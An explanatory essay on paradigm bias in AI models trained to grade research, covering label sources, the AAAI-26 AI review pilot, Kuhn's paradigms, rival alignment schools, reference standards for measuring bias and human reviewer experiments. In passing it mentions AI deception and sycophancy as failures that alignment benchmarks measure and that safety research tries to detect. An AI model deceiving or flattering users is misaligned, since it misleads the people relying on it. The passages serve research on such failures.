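# Paradigm bias in AI systems trained to judge research quality

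## AI graders of research and the paradigms they judge

An AI grader of research is a model that scores or ranks papers, proposals or ideas. Developers build many graders by training language models on past human judgments, such as peer reviews, citation counts, journal rankings, forum votes and expert preferences. When researchers in a field disagree about what good work looks like, most of these judgments usually come from the largest group. A grader trained on them may then hold everyone's work to that group's standards, which is roughly what paradigm bias means.

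### How a grader gets its standards

The simplest kind of AI grader is a prompted grader, which a developer makes by giving a general language model only written instructions, such as to rate a paper's originality from 1 to 10. To make a trained grader, the developer also adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, using examples of better and worse research. Each example has a label, the recorded judgment that the model should learn to reproduce. Developers also use labels to test both kinds of grader.

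Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced articles from eight disciplines to short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. They then trained small models to predict which of four prestige tiers each article's journal belonged to. The best trained model in each field was right between 55.0 and 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 32 per cent for leading general models given only a prompt and 25 per cent for guessing.

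Journal tier is one of five common kinds of label:

- A review score is the mark that a referee gave; *ProReviewer* (2026) uses the initial scores of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference.
- A citation comparison records which of two similar papers other researchers cited more, as in Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*.
- A journal tier is the prestige class of the journal that published the work.
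- A vote total is what a forum's readers awarded; Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, train on Reddit conversations, though not on research.
- An expert preference is a specialist's rating or choice; *TIGER* (2026) fits a separate grader to each rater.

A grader becomes a reward model when developers use its scores to train another model. Tong and colleagues first assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained a grader called Scientific Judge to pick the more cited paper in each pair from the titles and abstracts. It received a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 for an incorrect one. They then trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-up ideas to a given paper. Scientific Thinker produced several ideas at a time, Scientific Judge compared each idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. This trained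 Scientific Thinker to produce ideas that win these comparisons, so any bias in Scientific Judge would pass into the research that Scientific Thinker proposes.

Tong and colleagues report the grader's pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the same paper as the label. Training raised one mid-sized model from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model given only a prompt, reached 81.6, so a prompted grader can come close to a trained one. But pairwise accuracy measures only agreement with the label, so if citations are a poor guide to quality in some part of a field, a grader can score very well and still judge that part badly.

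### Why people want graders

Conferences receive more papers than their reviewers can read with care. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) received more than 30,000 submissions, up from about 15,000 the year before. It needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous size, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, by the organisers Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026). At ICLR 2026, about 20 per cent of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and ICLR expects a much higher share for 2027. Some reviewers already use AI, even when it is banned. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a survey conducted after ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with over 24,000 papers. Of the respondents who had reviewed under a complete ban on language models, 22.5 per cent said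 that they had used one anyway.

AAAI responded by making AI an official part of the process. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review at AAAI-26 received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. An OpenAI model reviewed each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then criticised and revised its own draft. All the reviews were ready in under a day, at less than a dollar per paper. The system reviewed papers but did not grade them. Its reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) reserved subjective judgments and all decisions for people.

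Authors and committee members who chose to answer a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the widest lead in spotting technical errors. Their most frequent complaint was that the AI reviews often misjudged a paper's novelty, significance and impact. When Biswas and colleagues inserted errors into published papers, the system's final reviews showed a similar weakness, catching 76 per cent of the errors of correctness but only 45 per cent of the flaws that bore on significance. Researchers from different schools can usually agree that an equation is wrong but are much less likely to agree on what is significant.

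In its FAQ, AAAI said that senior committee members would deal with topical biases from the model's training data by inspecting the reviews for statements that indicate bias. This can catch a prejudiced sentence, but it would probably miss a bias that shows only across thousands of reviews, each reasonable when read alone. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, makes the related complaint that the organisers tell readers little about the values and preferences that shape the underlying models. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, again without ratings and with people making every decision.

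AI review is appealing for its quality as well as for the relief it offers tired reviewers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of 124 social-science and other scholarly papers with reviews by well-paid experts, and the AI reviews did better on every criterion. However, the study compared the quality of the comments, and a reviewer can write excellent comments on a paper and still be wrong about whether it matters.

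There is also a need for an automated way to judge research ideas, which no number of extra reviewers would meet. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as with a proof or a piece of code, but Gong and colleagues point out that no such check exists for deciding which untested idea deserves a scientist's time. This problem is acute in AI safety research. Some of that research forecasts the risks of systems that nobody has built yet, and some tries to detect deception, which requires correct claims about a model's beliefs and intentions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) expect that AI may have to take over part of this research if AI development outpaces the human effort. Developers would then need to measure how good the AI's research judgment is. For the questions that are hardest to verify, Baig and colleagues see no ground truth to use except the judgment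 of experienced researchers.

### Kuhn on paradigms

Tong and colleagues defend using citations as a label for research quality by drawing on the philosopher David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They argue that in science, the research community delivers that verdict. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave reasons to ask which community should count and who decides that its judges are qualified.

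In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists learn their trade less from rules than from paradigms, achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". Newton's *Principia* and Lavoisier's chemistry were examples. A physics student who works through the inclined plane and the pendulum gradually learns to see new problems as variants of them. The student also absorbs a sense of which questions are worth asking and what an answer has to look like, often without being able to put it into words.

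Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely. In a 1969 postscript, he reported that a sympathetic reader had counted at least twenty-two uses, and he separated two of them. One is a model example, and the other is the whole body of commitments that a scientific community shares, including these examples. The broader sense is more useful for thinking about graders. In this sense, a paradigm is a set of shared assumptions, methods and model examples that determines what counts as a good question and as good evidence. A school is the group of researchers who work within a paradigm.

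Kuhn called rival paradigms incommensurable, a term from mathematics for quantities with no common measure. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits into both a whole number of times. Rival schools lack a common measure partly because they disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory of motion because it took the attraction between bodies as given and didn't explain it. A change of paradigm can also drop a question that the old school had answered. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a supposed substance that burning releases, could explain why the metals are so alike, but chemists stopped asking that question after Lavoisier. Arguments between schools therefore tend to be partly circular, since each paradigm does rather well by its own criteria and falls short on some of its rival's.

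Kuhn still thought paradigms could be compared, because scientists of all schools share some values, such as accuracy, even if they apply them differently. He wrote mostly about paradigms that replace one another, but he also described fields in which several schools worked side by side. Before Benjamin Franklin, for example, one group of electrical researchers treated attraction as the basic phenomenon, while another thought repulsion was equally basic. Each group gave most weight to the effects its own theory explained best.

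### Two schools of AI alignment research

AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, is divided into schools, much as the study of electricity was before Franklin. One school, which grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants a mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, before anyone relies on experiments. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares argued that even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody would know how to write a program that pursues a goal as simple as filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. He concluded that the field lacks understanding. The school's model achievements are therefore theorems and sharper statements of problems. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, gives an algorithm that assigns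 sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, though the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

The other school experiments on current models and considers a measured change in them a good result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner observe that public benchmarks already measure many failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They had AI agents propose training methods and data that would improve a model's results on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general ability. The best methods significantly reduced failures across ten categories.

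Each school has a serious complaint about the other's work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, put the theorists' case as a dialogue in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). In it, engineers keep building better rockets and plan to steer around difficulties as they arise, but nobody knows, even in principle, where to point a rocket so that it reaches the moon. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he added that many of a very capable AI's problems will not appear in systems weak enough to study safely. If that is right, success with today's models is poor evidence about the more capable models that matter most.

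The AI company Anthropic gave the experimenters' reply in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It argued that science rarely advances without close contact with what it studies, and that the range of possible systems and failures is too large to explore by theory alone. Theorists who try may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

Experimenters and theorists can weigh the same fact differently. Anthropic concedes that the evaluations in the project Chen and colleagues describe are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. An experimenter will take this as a reason to build better evaluations, while a theorist will see it as more or less the whole objection to such work. A theorist will value *Logical Induction* for clearing up a confusion, but an experimenter may want to know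 which observed failure the theorem helps to prevent.

Kuhn's vocabulary fits these schools only loosely. Researchers in each school read the other's work, some do both kinds, and plenty of alignment research belongs to neither. MIRI itself turned mainly to policy and public communication in 2024. But the schools do disagree about which problems come first and what evidence bears on them, and venues that judge research have to take some position on this, even if only a mild one. For example, the call for papers for the alignment track at AAAI's 2027 conference especially encourages papers that release open datasets, reproducible code or practical evaluation tools. The call excludes nobody, since the track also welcomes formal safety cases and the conference accepts theoretical contributions, but a paper like *Logical Induction* has no dataset to release.

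Suppose there are two schools of research, and a grader learns from labels that come mostly from the majority school. When it grades work from both schools, its scores may reflect how good the research is or how closely it resembles the majority's work.

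## What counts as paradigm bias

To tell which of these a grader's scores reflect, an evaluator has to compare them with another judgment of the same papers, which serves as the reference standard. The grader's error on a paper is its score minus the reference score. Paradigm bias is a gap between schools in the average error. With two schools, A and B:

bias in favour of A = average error on A's papers − average error on B's papers

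A negative result means that the grader favours B.

The formula uses a gap because a grader can be too generous to everyone. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two models review 165 ICLR submissions. The models' average scores for different groups of papers ran from 7.0 to 8.1, while human reviewers' averages ran from 3.4 to 6.8. Those errors are large, but if two schools benefit from them equally, they don't count as paradigm bias between those schools.

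The formula uses errors rather than raw scores because a difference in raw scores may be justified. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define bias as an unjustified direct causal effect. They add that data alone cannot show whether an effect is justified, since that is an ethical question. Anyone who uses the formula answers that question by choosing a reference standard.

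Traag and Waltman also distinguish a bias from a disparity, which is a direct or indirect causal effect with a bias somewhere along its path. Their example is Duke Power, an American employer that required a high-school diploma for work that did not call for one. Race affected an applicant's chance of having a diploma, so the rule produced a racial disparity in hiring. Much paradigm bias probably works this way. A grader may take marks off any paper without a dataset, and theorists seldom have one, so it can mark down a theorist's paper without recognising it as theoretical work. The gap in average error includes this indirect effect, so in Traag and Waltman's terms it is closer to a disparity than to a bias.

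A common definition of bias would miss such a case. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers usually define bias in peer review as a failure of impartiality, and that an impartial reviewer applies the same criteria to every submission. A grader that applies school A's criteria to every submission is impartial in this sense.

### Four reference standards

*Bias in Peer Review of Forensic Psychiatry Publications* (2025) defines bias as "systematic deviation from the truth", but nobody can look up a paper's true quality. Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013) observed in *Bias in peer review* that talk of bias rests on an implicit ideal, which raises further questions once stated. Paradigm bias could be judged against at least four ideals, and conclusions about the same grader can differ greatly depending on which one is used.

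Thelwall (2026) suggests in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* that the correct score is the mean, or the most common score, that a large group of experts would give. Suppose that 80 per cent of a field's experts belong to school A and 20 per cent to school B, and that members of the same school agree with one another. The experts score each of four papers out of 10, and a grader trained on all their scores learns to reproduce the mean for each paper exactly.

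| Paper | A's experts | B's experts | Grader | Error by the mean of all experts | Error by the own-school panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (A's work) | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| P2 (A's work) | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| P3 (B's work) | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| P4 (B's work) | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | 0 | −1.6 |

The size and direction of this grader's bias depend on which score counts as correct. If it is the mean of all experts' scores, the grader makes no errors and has no bias. If it is the score that a paper's own school would give, the grader underrates A's work by 0.5 on average and B's by 2.8, a bias of 2.3 points in favour of A. If it is the most common score, which Thelwall's definition also allows, the correct scores are those of A's experts, who are the majority. The grader then underrates A's work by 0.5 and overrates B's by 0.7, a bias of 1.2 points in favour of B.

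The mean of all experts' scores is a sensible standard for testing whether a grader predicts what the field's reviewers would say, but it depends on how many experts each school has. If B hired until the schools were equal in size, the correct score for P3 would rise from 5.0 to 6.5 and the correct score for P1 would fall from 7.2 to 6.0, so P3 would outrank P1 even though neither paper had changed. The standard also rules out the possibility that the experts as a group are biased. Thelwall reports that experts seemed to give qualitative research lower scores in Britain's 2021 national research assessment, and calls it perhaps a philosophical question whether this is a human bias, but under this standard the lower scores could not count as bias.

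An own-school panel consists of experts from the school in which the authors did the work. Its members know which problems are hard and what a good solution looks like, and outsiders often don't. But they also have an interest in the verdict. In *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues report that result for neuroscience papers at the journal PLOS ONE. A high rating could mean that the author suggested a friend, or that the author suggested one of the few people who understand the method. A deeper difficulty is Kuhn's point that each paradigm does rather well by its own criteria. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston could have assembled a competent panel that would praise the best work on phlogiston.

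A different approach keeps the contribution fixed and changes the idiom. Someone rewrites P3 as a member of A would have presented it, with A's vocabulary and model examples but the same question and result. If the grader gives 5.0 to the original and 6.5 to the new version, the original idiom lowered the score by 1.5 points. Rewriting may change a score by itself, so the evaluator should also rewrite some of A's papers in B's idiom and paraphrase others within their own. This test doesn't require anyone to agree on how good P3 is, but it can't change the kind of contribution a paper makes. *Logical Induction* would still be a theorem after any amount of rewriting. An experimenter would still find no experiment in it, and adding one would change the contribution. The test therefore catches the part of paradigm bias that comes from presentation and probably misses much of the rest.

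Judging work by later vindication means waiting to see whether it holds up. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, most geologists rejected the idea, and it wasn't generally accepted until the 1960s. A grader trained on reviews from the 1920s would have been badly wrong about drift. But Wegener's critics were right that the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent, so that part of his argument deserved a low mark. Vindication shows that a claim was true, but not necessarily that the paper was good.

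It is also slow, and researchers who cannot wait for decades usually measure it by citations. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, describe a 1994 study by Laband and Piette, who found that journals were more likely to accept papers by authors with ties to their editors, and that these papers later tended to be cited more. The editors may have picked better work, or the connections that helped a paper into the journal may also have helped it get cited. The same doubt applies to papers from a majority school, and a paper that nobody publishes or follows up may never get the chance to be vindicated.

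None of these standards is good enough to use alone, and a figure for paradigm bias means little unless the evaluator says which standard it is based on. The evidence would be most persuasive if standards with unrelated flaws agreed. For instance, if an own-school panel and a rewriting test both show a gap, the panelists' partisanship cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not make the grader give the same contribution different scores.

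### Affiliation, topic, style and novelty

A grader may also respond to features that correlate with a school of thought, such as the university where most of its members work. Affiliation bias is much easier to test for than paradigm bias, because an evaluator can change the university on a paper's first page and leave the rest of the text alone. Both copies contain the same research, so any reference standard would give them the same score. Any consistent difference between the grader's scores is therefore bias, and the evaluator doesn't need to establish how good the paper is.

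Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, ran such an audit on 252 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, half accepted and half rejected. They attached invented authors from eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities to each paper and asked nine models for ratings. Every model favoured the highly ranked universities, though most comparisons ended in a tie. For the accepted papers, GPT-4o Mini gave a higher rating with the highly ranked affiliation in 15.3 per cent of comparisons and with the lower-ranked one in 6.2 per cent.

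For seven of the models, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model assigned to each. Ministral 8B's final whole-number ratings for accepted papers tied 94.2 per cent of the time, but on the weighted ratings the stronger university scored higher in 68.6 per cent of comparisons and the weaker one in 26.6 per cent. These percentages count even trivial differences, but they suggest that a grader can look neutral simply because its scale is coarse.

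Howell and colleagues found a small but consistent effect of university affiliation. They gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* under the names of Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities nearby, and collected 402,500 responses. They first had to disguise the papers, because the model could identify who wrote six of them. A less prestigious affiliation lowered the model's quality scores by about 1.0 per cent when it acted as an editor and 0.6 per cent when it acted as a reviewer. The drop in editor scores appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent, but this result is statistically fragile.

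Pataranutaporn and colleagues varied the authors' names and institutions on 330 economics papers, using six institutions and an anonymous version of each paper. Across 8,910 evaluations, at least three of the four models rated papers attributed to elite institutions above the anonymous versions. Prestige also affects which papers models recommend. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that 39.2 per cent of eight models' recommendations changed when only the signs of authority changed, and that the venue's prestige mattered more than the authors' institution.

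Alharbi found no such effect. One model's average score was 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 for those with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 for those with obscure ones, and the other model's scores varied just as little. But both models also gave nearly the same scores to papers that human reviewers had clearly accepted as to papers they had clearly rejected. A grader that barely responds to quality may not respond to much else either, so these results are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear.

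People can be far more sensitive to authors' names than any of these models are. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber and others, who sent the same finance manuscript, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author, to 3,300 potential reviewers. Of those who saw the laureate's name, 22.6 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 65.4 per cent of those who saw only the co-author's.

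Most of the models in these audits are now old, but newer ones still react to labels. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents, changing only the name in the file's title. On average, Gemini scored a document "from Chen" just 0.05 points below the same document "from Sergey", but it scored Chen's version 0.24 points higher on one document and 0.35 points lower on another. Similarly, a grader might overrate half of school B's papers and underrate the other half, and its average error could still be close to zero. An evaluator should therefore report the spread of errors along with the gap.

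Nobody can swap a paper's paradigm the way Popov swapped names. Traag and Waltman raise this problem for interdisciplinary research, which some studies suggest receives biased citations. They ask whether making a paper less interdisciplinary would also require changing its topic, style and analysis. A paradigm is at least as hard to separate from the rest of a paper, because it helps determine which question the authors asked and what they accepted as an answer. Once the text changes, the two versions may deserve different scores, and the evaluator again has to choose a reference standard.

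An evaluator can at best hold the most likely rival explanations fixed, one at a time. One of these is topic bias, a preference for some subjects over others. Thelwall, for example, found that one model gave higher scores to articles on viruses and genes than to those on surveys and students. Two schools often study the same subject, as the electrical researchers before Franklin did, so comparing their papers on one topic removes most of this effect. Some of it will remain because schools also differ in which topics they think are worth studying.

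Style bias concerns prose and formatting. Popov cites a finding that readers think better of papers typeset in LaTeX, the standard software in mathematics and physics. If a grader had the same preference, it would favor any school whose members use LaTeX, and the evaluator could prevent this by formatting every paper alike.

Novelty bias is a penalty for unusual work from any school. Traag and Waltman mention research by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, who found that more novel work is less likely to appear in high-impact journals. Comparing routine papers helps distinguish novelty bias from paradigm bias. If a grader scores a minor extension of a well-known result in school B below an equally routine paper from school A, novelty is a poor explanation, because the extension is not novel to anyone in B. But a grader trained mostly on A's work may treat a routine paper from B as unusual. In that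 case, the penalty for unusual work produces the paradigm bias.

### Hard cases

One school's work may really be worse than another's. If A's papers deserve an average of 7 and B's an average of 5, a grader that awards 7 and 5 has no bias, since the definition does not require schools to get equal scores. But a grader that ignores the school and gives every paper a 6 underrates A's work by 1 and overrates B's by 1, which counts as a bias of 2 points in favour of B under the formula. Any grader that gives good and bad papers nearly the same score, as Alharbi's models did, will favour the weaker school in this way. Comparing papers with the same reference score avoids this problem. If the grader scores A's and B's papers alike among those that deserve a 6, and also among those that deserve an 8, it isn't responding to the school.

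It is harder to establish that B's work is worse. A low mean score from all experts may only reflect B's small membership, and B's own panel is unlikely to say that B's work is worse. The case against B would have to rest on evidence that B's members also accept, such as the failure of a prediction they made.

A school can also overrate its own work. Suppose B's panel marks its school's work 2 points too high and A's panel is accurate, so P3 deserves 7 and P4 deserves 3. The grader then underrates B's work by 0.8 points on average, and its bias in favour of A shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.3. If A's panel also marks its school's work 2 points too high, the bias returns to 2.3, because overrating changes the bias only when one school does it more than the other.

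The scores alone cannot show this. In the example, each school gives its own two papers an average of 7, A's experts give B's papers 3.5, and B's experts give A's papers 4.5. These scores fit equally well with A undervaluing B's papers and with B overvaluing them. Slipping papers with deliberate errors into each panel's pile, much as Alharbi did with the models, would be a partial check. A panel that gives high marks to a broken proof from its own school is not a reliable standard. But this check would not reveal whether a school that is strict about errors still exaggerates the importance of its questions.

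Some papers belong to no school, or to none that an evaluator can identify. In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025) used database searches to collect sociology articles from pairs of contrasting paradigms. One of them classified 200 of the articles without seeing which paradigm each was supposed to represent. Only 66 per cent matched the intended paradigm, and about one in eight fitted neither paradigm in its pair. After the researchers tightened the paradigms and the searches, 87 per cent of a new sample matched, and 16 of 200 articles still fitted neither.

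Sorting mistakes can make a bias look smaller than it is. If one in five of the papers filed under each school really came from the other, and so went to the wrong panel, the bias of 2.3 points in the example would appear to be about 1.6. A paper that fits neither school has no own-school panel. An evaluator can ask both panels to score it and report the two errors separately, but should not force it into a school just to make the calculation possible. An audit should not drop such papers either. They include the first papers of any new school, and studies that combine approaches. For example, if a study proves a modest theorem about agents and then tests it roughly on a current model, theorists may find it shallow and experimenters may find it unfinished.

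## Do reviews, citations and journal rankings carry a paradigm's standards?

An AI grader can learn a school of thought's standards from its training labels only if the labels reflect those standards. Low scores for one school's work don't prove that they do, because the work may be worse. The best evidence comes from experiments that show people two versions of the same work, changing only how it bears on their own school.

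### Reviews

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) ran such an experiment on behaviourists, psychologists who explain behaviour largely through rewards and punishments. Their critics argued that rewarding a child for an activity could undermine the child's own interest in it. Mahoney wrote up a fictitious study of this question, in which some preschool children won toys for solving puzzles, and researchers recorded how much the children played with the puzzles after the prizes stopped. He sent it to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which energetically promoted behaviourism, and received 67 reviews.

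Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods. One group saw a graph that supported behaviourism. A second group saw the same curves, but Mahoney had swapped the labels for the rewarded children and the children who only had access to the puzzles, so the graph counted against behaviourism. A third group saw no results. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| | Results for behaviourism | Results against it | No results |
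|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated the methods 1.8 points lower when the results were unwelcome, although the description of the methods was identical. Reviewers who saw no results made recommendations about as favourable as those who saw welcome results, which suggests that unwelcome results made reviewers harsher. The manuscript also contained an unintended mistake, a claim that eight children had been divided into groups of three. Of the reviewers who saw welcome results, 25 per cent noticed it, compared with 71 per cent of those who saw unwelcome results.

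A behaviourist could defend giving extra scrutiny to results that contradict behaviourism. If a theory has a good record, a result that contradicts it is some evidence that the study went wrong, so a reviewer has reason to look harder for a fault. But even if the extra scrutiny is reasonable, it makes the score depend on what the reviewer's school already believes, and that belief then influences a grader trained on the score.

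The experiment has other weaknesses. The two groups that saw clear results had only 12 and 14 reviewers, and Mahoney inferred their allegiance from the journal they reviewed for. He recruited no critics of behaviourism, who might have shown the opposite preference. He also tested how reviewers treat an unwelcome finding reached by their own school's methods. Such a finding is easier to judge fairly than work built on a different idea of good evidence.

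A later study of 210 reviewers found the same pattern with a preference for positive findings. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), reports that Emerson and others sent reviewers for two orthopaedic journals a report of a clinical trial that found either a difference or none. The reviewers rated the methods higher when there was a difference and detected more errors when there was none. A preference for positive findings can't explain Mahoney's result, because both of his versions reported a difference, but the larger study makes it more believable that a paper's results can change how reviewers see its methods.

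People also respond to who is speaking. Most academic economists belong to the mainstream, which routinely assumes that people behave rationally and that markets clear. Heterodox economists, such as Marxists, Post-Keynesians and feminist economists, work outside it. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists. The study randomly showed each statement under a mainstream name, a less mainstream or non-mainstream name, or no name.

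When statements carried mainstream names, the economists' agreement averaged 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement was 0.26 points lower (22 per cent of a standard deviation) with non-mainstream names and 0.41 points lower with no name. Non-mainstream names therefore seem to have raised agreement, but by less than mainstream names did. The economists who saw no names knew that the researchers had withheld them, which may have made them more cautious. Yet 82 per cent of the participants said that only the content of an argument should count against it.

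Switching the named source from mainstream to non-mainstream lowered agreement by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation among far-left economists and 36 per cent among far-right ones. The non-mainstream sources were mostly to the left of the mainstream ones. Javdani and Chang reasoned that if economists were using the name as a clue to quality, and mainstream sources were simply more reliable, economists of all political views should have reacted in much the same way. A quality gap that everyone recognises therefore would not explain the difference. The results don't establish which economists judged the sources correctly, since the far left may have been too indulgent.

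Agreeing with a sentence in a survey is quite different from reviewing a paper, and the researchers roughly estimate that only about 15 per cent of the economists they approached took part. The effect on review scores is probably weaker where journals hide the authors' names, although a reference list can reveal a school of thought.

Real review scores are harder to interpret. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), Britain's national assessment of university research, expert panels score each piece of work from 1* to 4*. *Terms in journal articles associating with high quality* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) used confidential provisional scores from the 2021 round to analyse 122,331 journal articles in 34 fields. For each field, it tested which words and short phrases in the titles, abstracts and keywords were unusually common at one quality level.

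In several health fields, "double-blind" and "randomly assigned" were associated with high scores, while words such as "interviews", "themes" and "qualitative" were associated with low ones. Qualitative work also tended to score lower in the physical sciences and engineering combined, and in the social sciences. No term passed the statistical test in any arts or humanities field, but those fields had few articles.

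Thelwall and colleagues offer three explanations. Qualitative researchers may be less competent on average, world-leading work may be harder to do with qualitative methods, or assessors may not value qualitative research. The last is plausible in medicine, where formal hierarchies of evidence put randomised trials near the top and some leave out qualitative studies. An assessor who applies such a hierarchy brings one school's standard of evidence into the score. But a study of a few dozen patients may in fact tell us less than a large trial, and word counts can't show which explanation is right. The counts may also exaggerate the pattern, because expert qualitative researchers may name a specific technique without writing "qualitative".

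Stylistic terms were also associated with high scores, especially the phrase "here we show that". The word "we" appeared in 99 per cent of abstracts in *Nature*, compared with about 61 per cent of the assessed articles. Thelwall and colleagues think the phrase is a sign of a prestigious journal but only a weak sign of good research, so a panel's scores can reflect a journal's house style as well as a school of thought's view of evidence.

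Forum votes and expert preferences, which serve as labels in AI safety, are also verdicts by people who may belong to a school.

### Journal rankings

A journal tier gives every article in a journal the same label, regardless of the article's merits. If members of one school edit the top-ranked journals and turn away other schools' work, the tier will favour their school. Heterodox economists in Britain say this has happened to them, and that the Research Excellence Framework, which guided about £1.6 billion of research funding in 2016–17, has made it worse.

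The REF's rules forbid its panels to use journal rankings. Stockhammer, Dammerer and Kapur (2017), in *Research Excellence Framework 2014, Journal Ratings and the Marginalization of Heterodox Economics*, tested whether the scores follow the rankings anyway. Since the REF publishes results only for whole departments, they compared each department's average score with the average standing of the journals its articles appeared in. Journal standing explained 86 to 89 per cent of the variation in scores between economics departments. In politics and history, where they also counted the standing of book publishers, the figure was about 60 per cent.

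The economics panel received almost no heterodox work. Of the 2,388 articles that universities submitted to it, 56 came from journals open to heterodox economics, and 42 of those 56 came from a single journal that mostly published work using mainstream methods. Universities sent 46 articles from the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*, a leading heterodox journal, to the business panel and only four to the economics panel. They had some reason for caution, because the journal list that many business schools consult gives none of its top grades to journals open to heterodox work. The Association for Heterodox Economics' *Research Excellence Framework (REF)* also notes that neither the 2008 nor the 2014 economics panel had an identifiably heterodox member. The REF scores are therefore very weak evidence of how the panel would have judged heterodox articles.

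Department averages can't show that the panel copied the rankings either. Selby and Firth (2020), in *Judging a book by its cover*, use an election to explain why. If 70 per cent of a district's voters are black and 40 per cent of all voters turn out, black turnout could be anywhere from 14 to 57 per cent, and white turnout anywhere from 0 to 100. Likewise, if a department has 70 per cent of its articles in leading journals and 40 per cent of all its articles get top scores, the articles in leading journals may have earned all the top scores or only a quarter of them. Comparing many departments narrows the possibilities, but good departments may write better articles and place them in better journals.

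Scores for individual articles show a looser link. Stockhammer and colleagues describe a study by Pidd and Broadbent of 1,000 pieces of work submitted to the business panel. About half received exactly the grade their journal's rating would predict. Work from journals rated 4 averaged 3.2, and work from journals rated 1 averaged 1.9. *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?*, by Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), compares REF scores for 96,031 articles with the citation rates of their journals. Across 27 broad fields, the correlation ranged from 0.11 to 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper also reports an earlier analysis of the 2014 round, in which economics had the highest correlation of any field, at 0.67.

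Defenders of rankings take these correlations to suggest that journals sort articles by quality reasonably well. Hole (2017), in *Ranking Economics Journals Using Data From a National Research Evaluation Exercise*, infers a ranking of economics journals from the REF results and presents it as a measure of the average quality of each journal's papers, as judged by the panel. A journal's standing also depends on decisions by many editors, reviewers and citing authors, so one person's whim affects it less than it affects a single review.

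Some criticism of heterodox work comes from people sympathetic to it. The publicity for economist Geoffrey Hodgson's book about heterodox economics, on his page *Future for heterodox economics*, lists "insufficient quality control" among the things that went wrong. Heise replies in *Is there a future for heterodox economics?* that access to professorships matters more than raising the quality of research. They could both be right, since a school of thought with few professors has few people to referee its papers.

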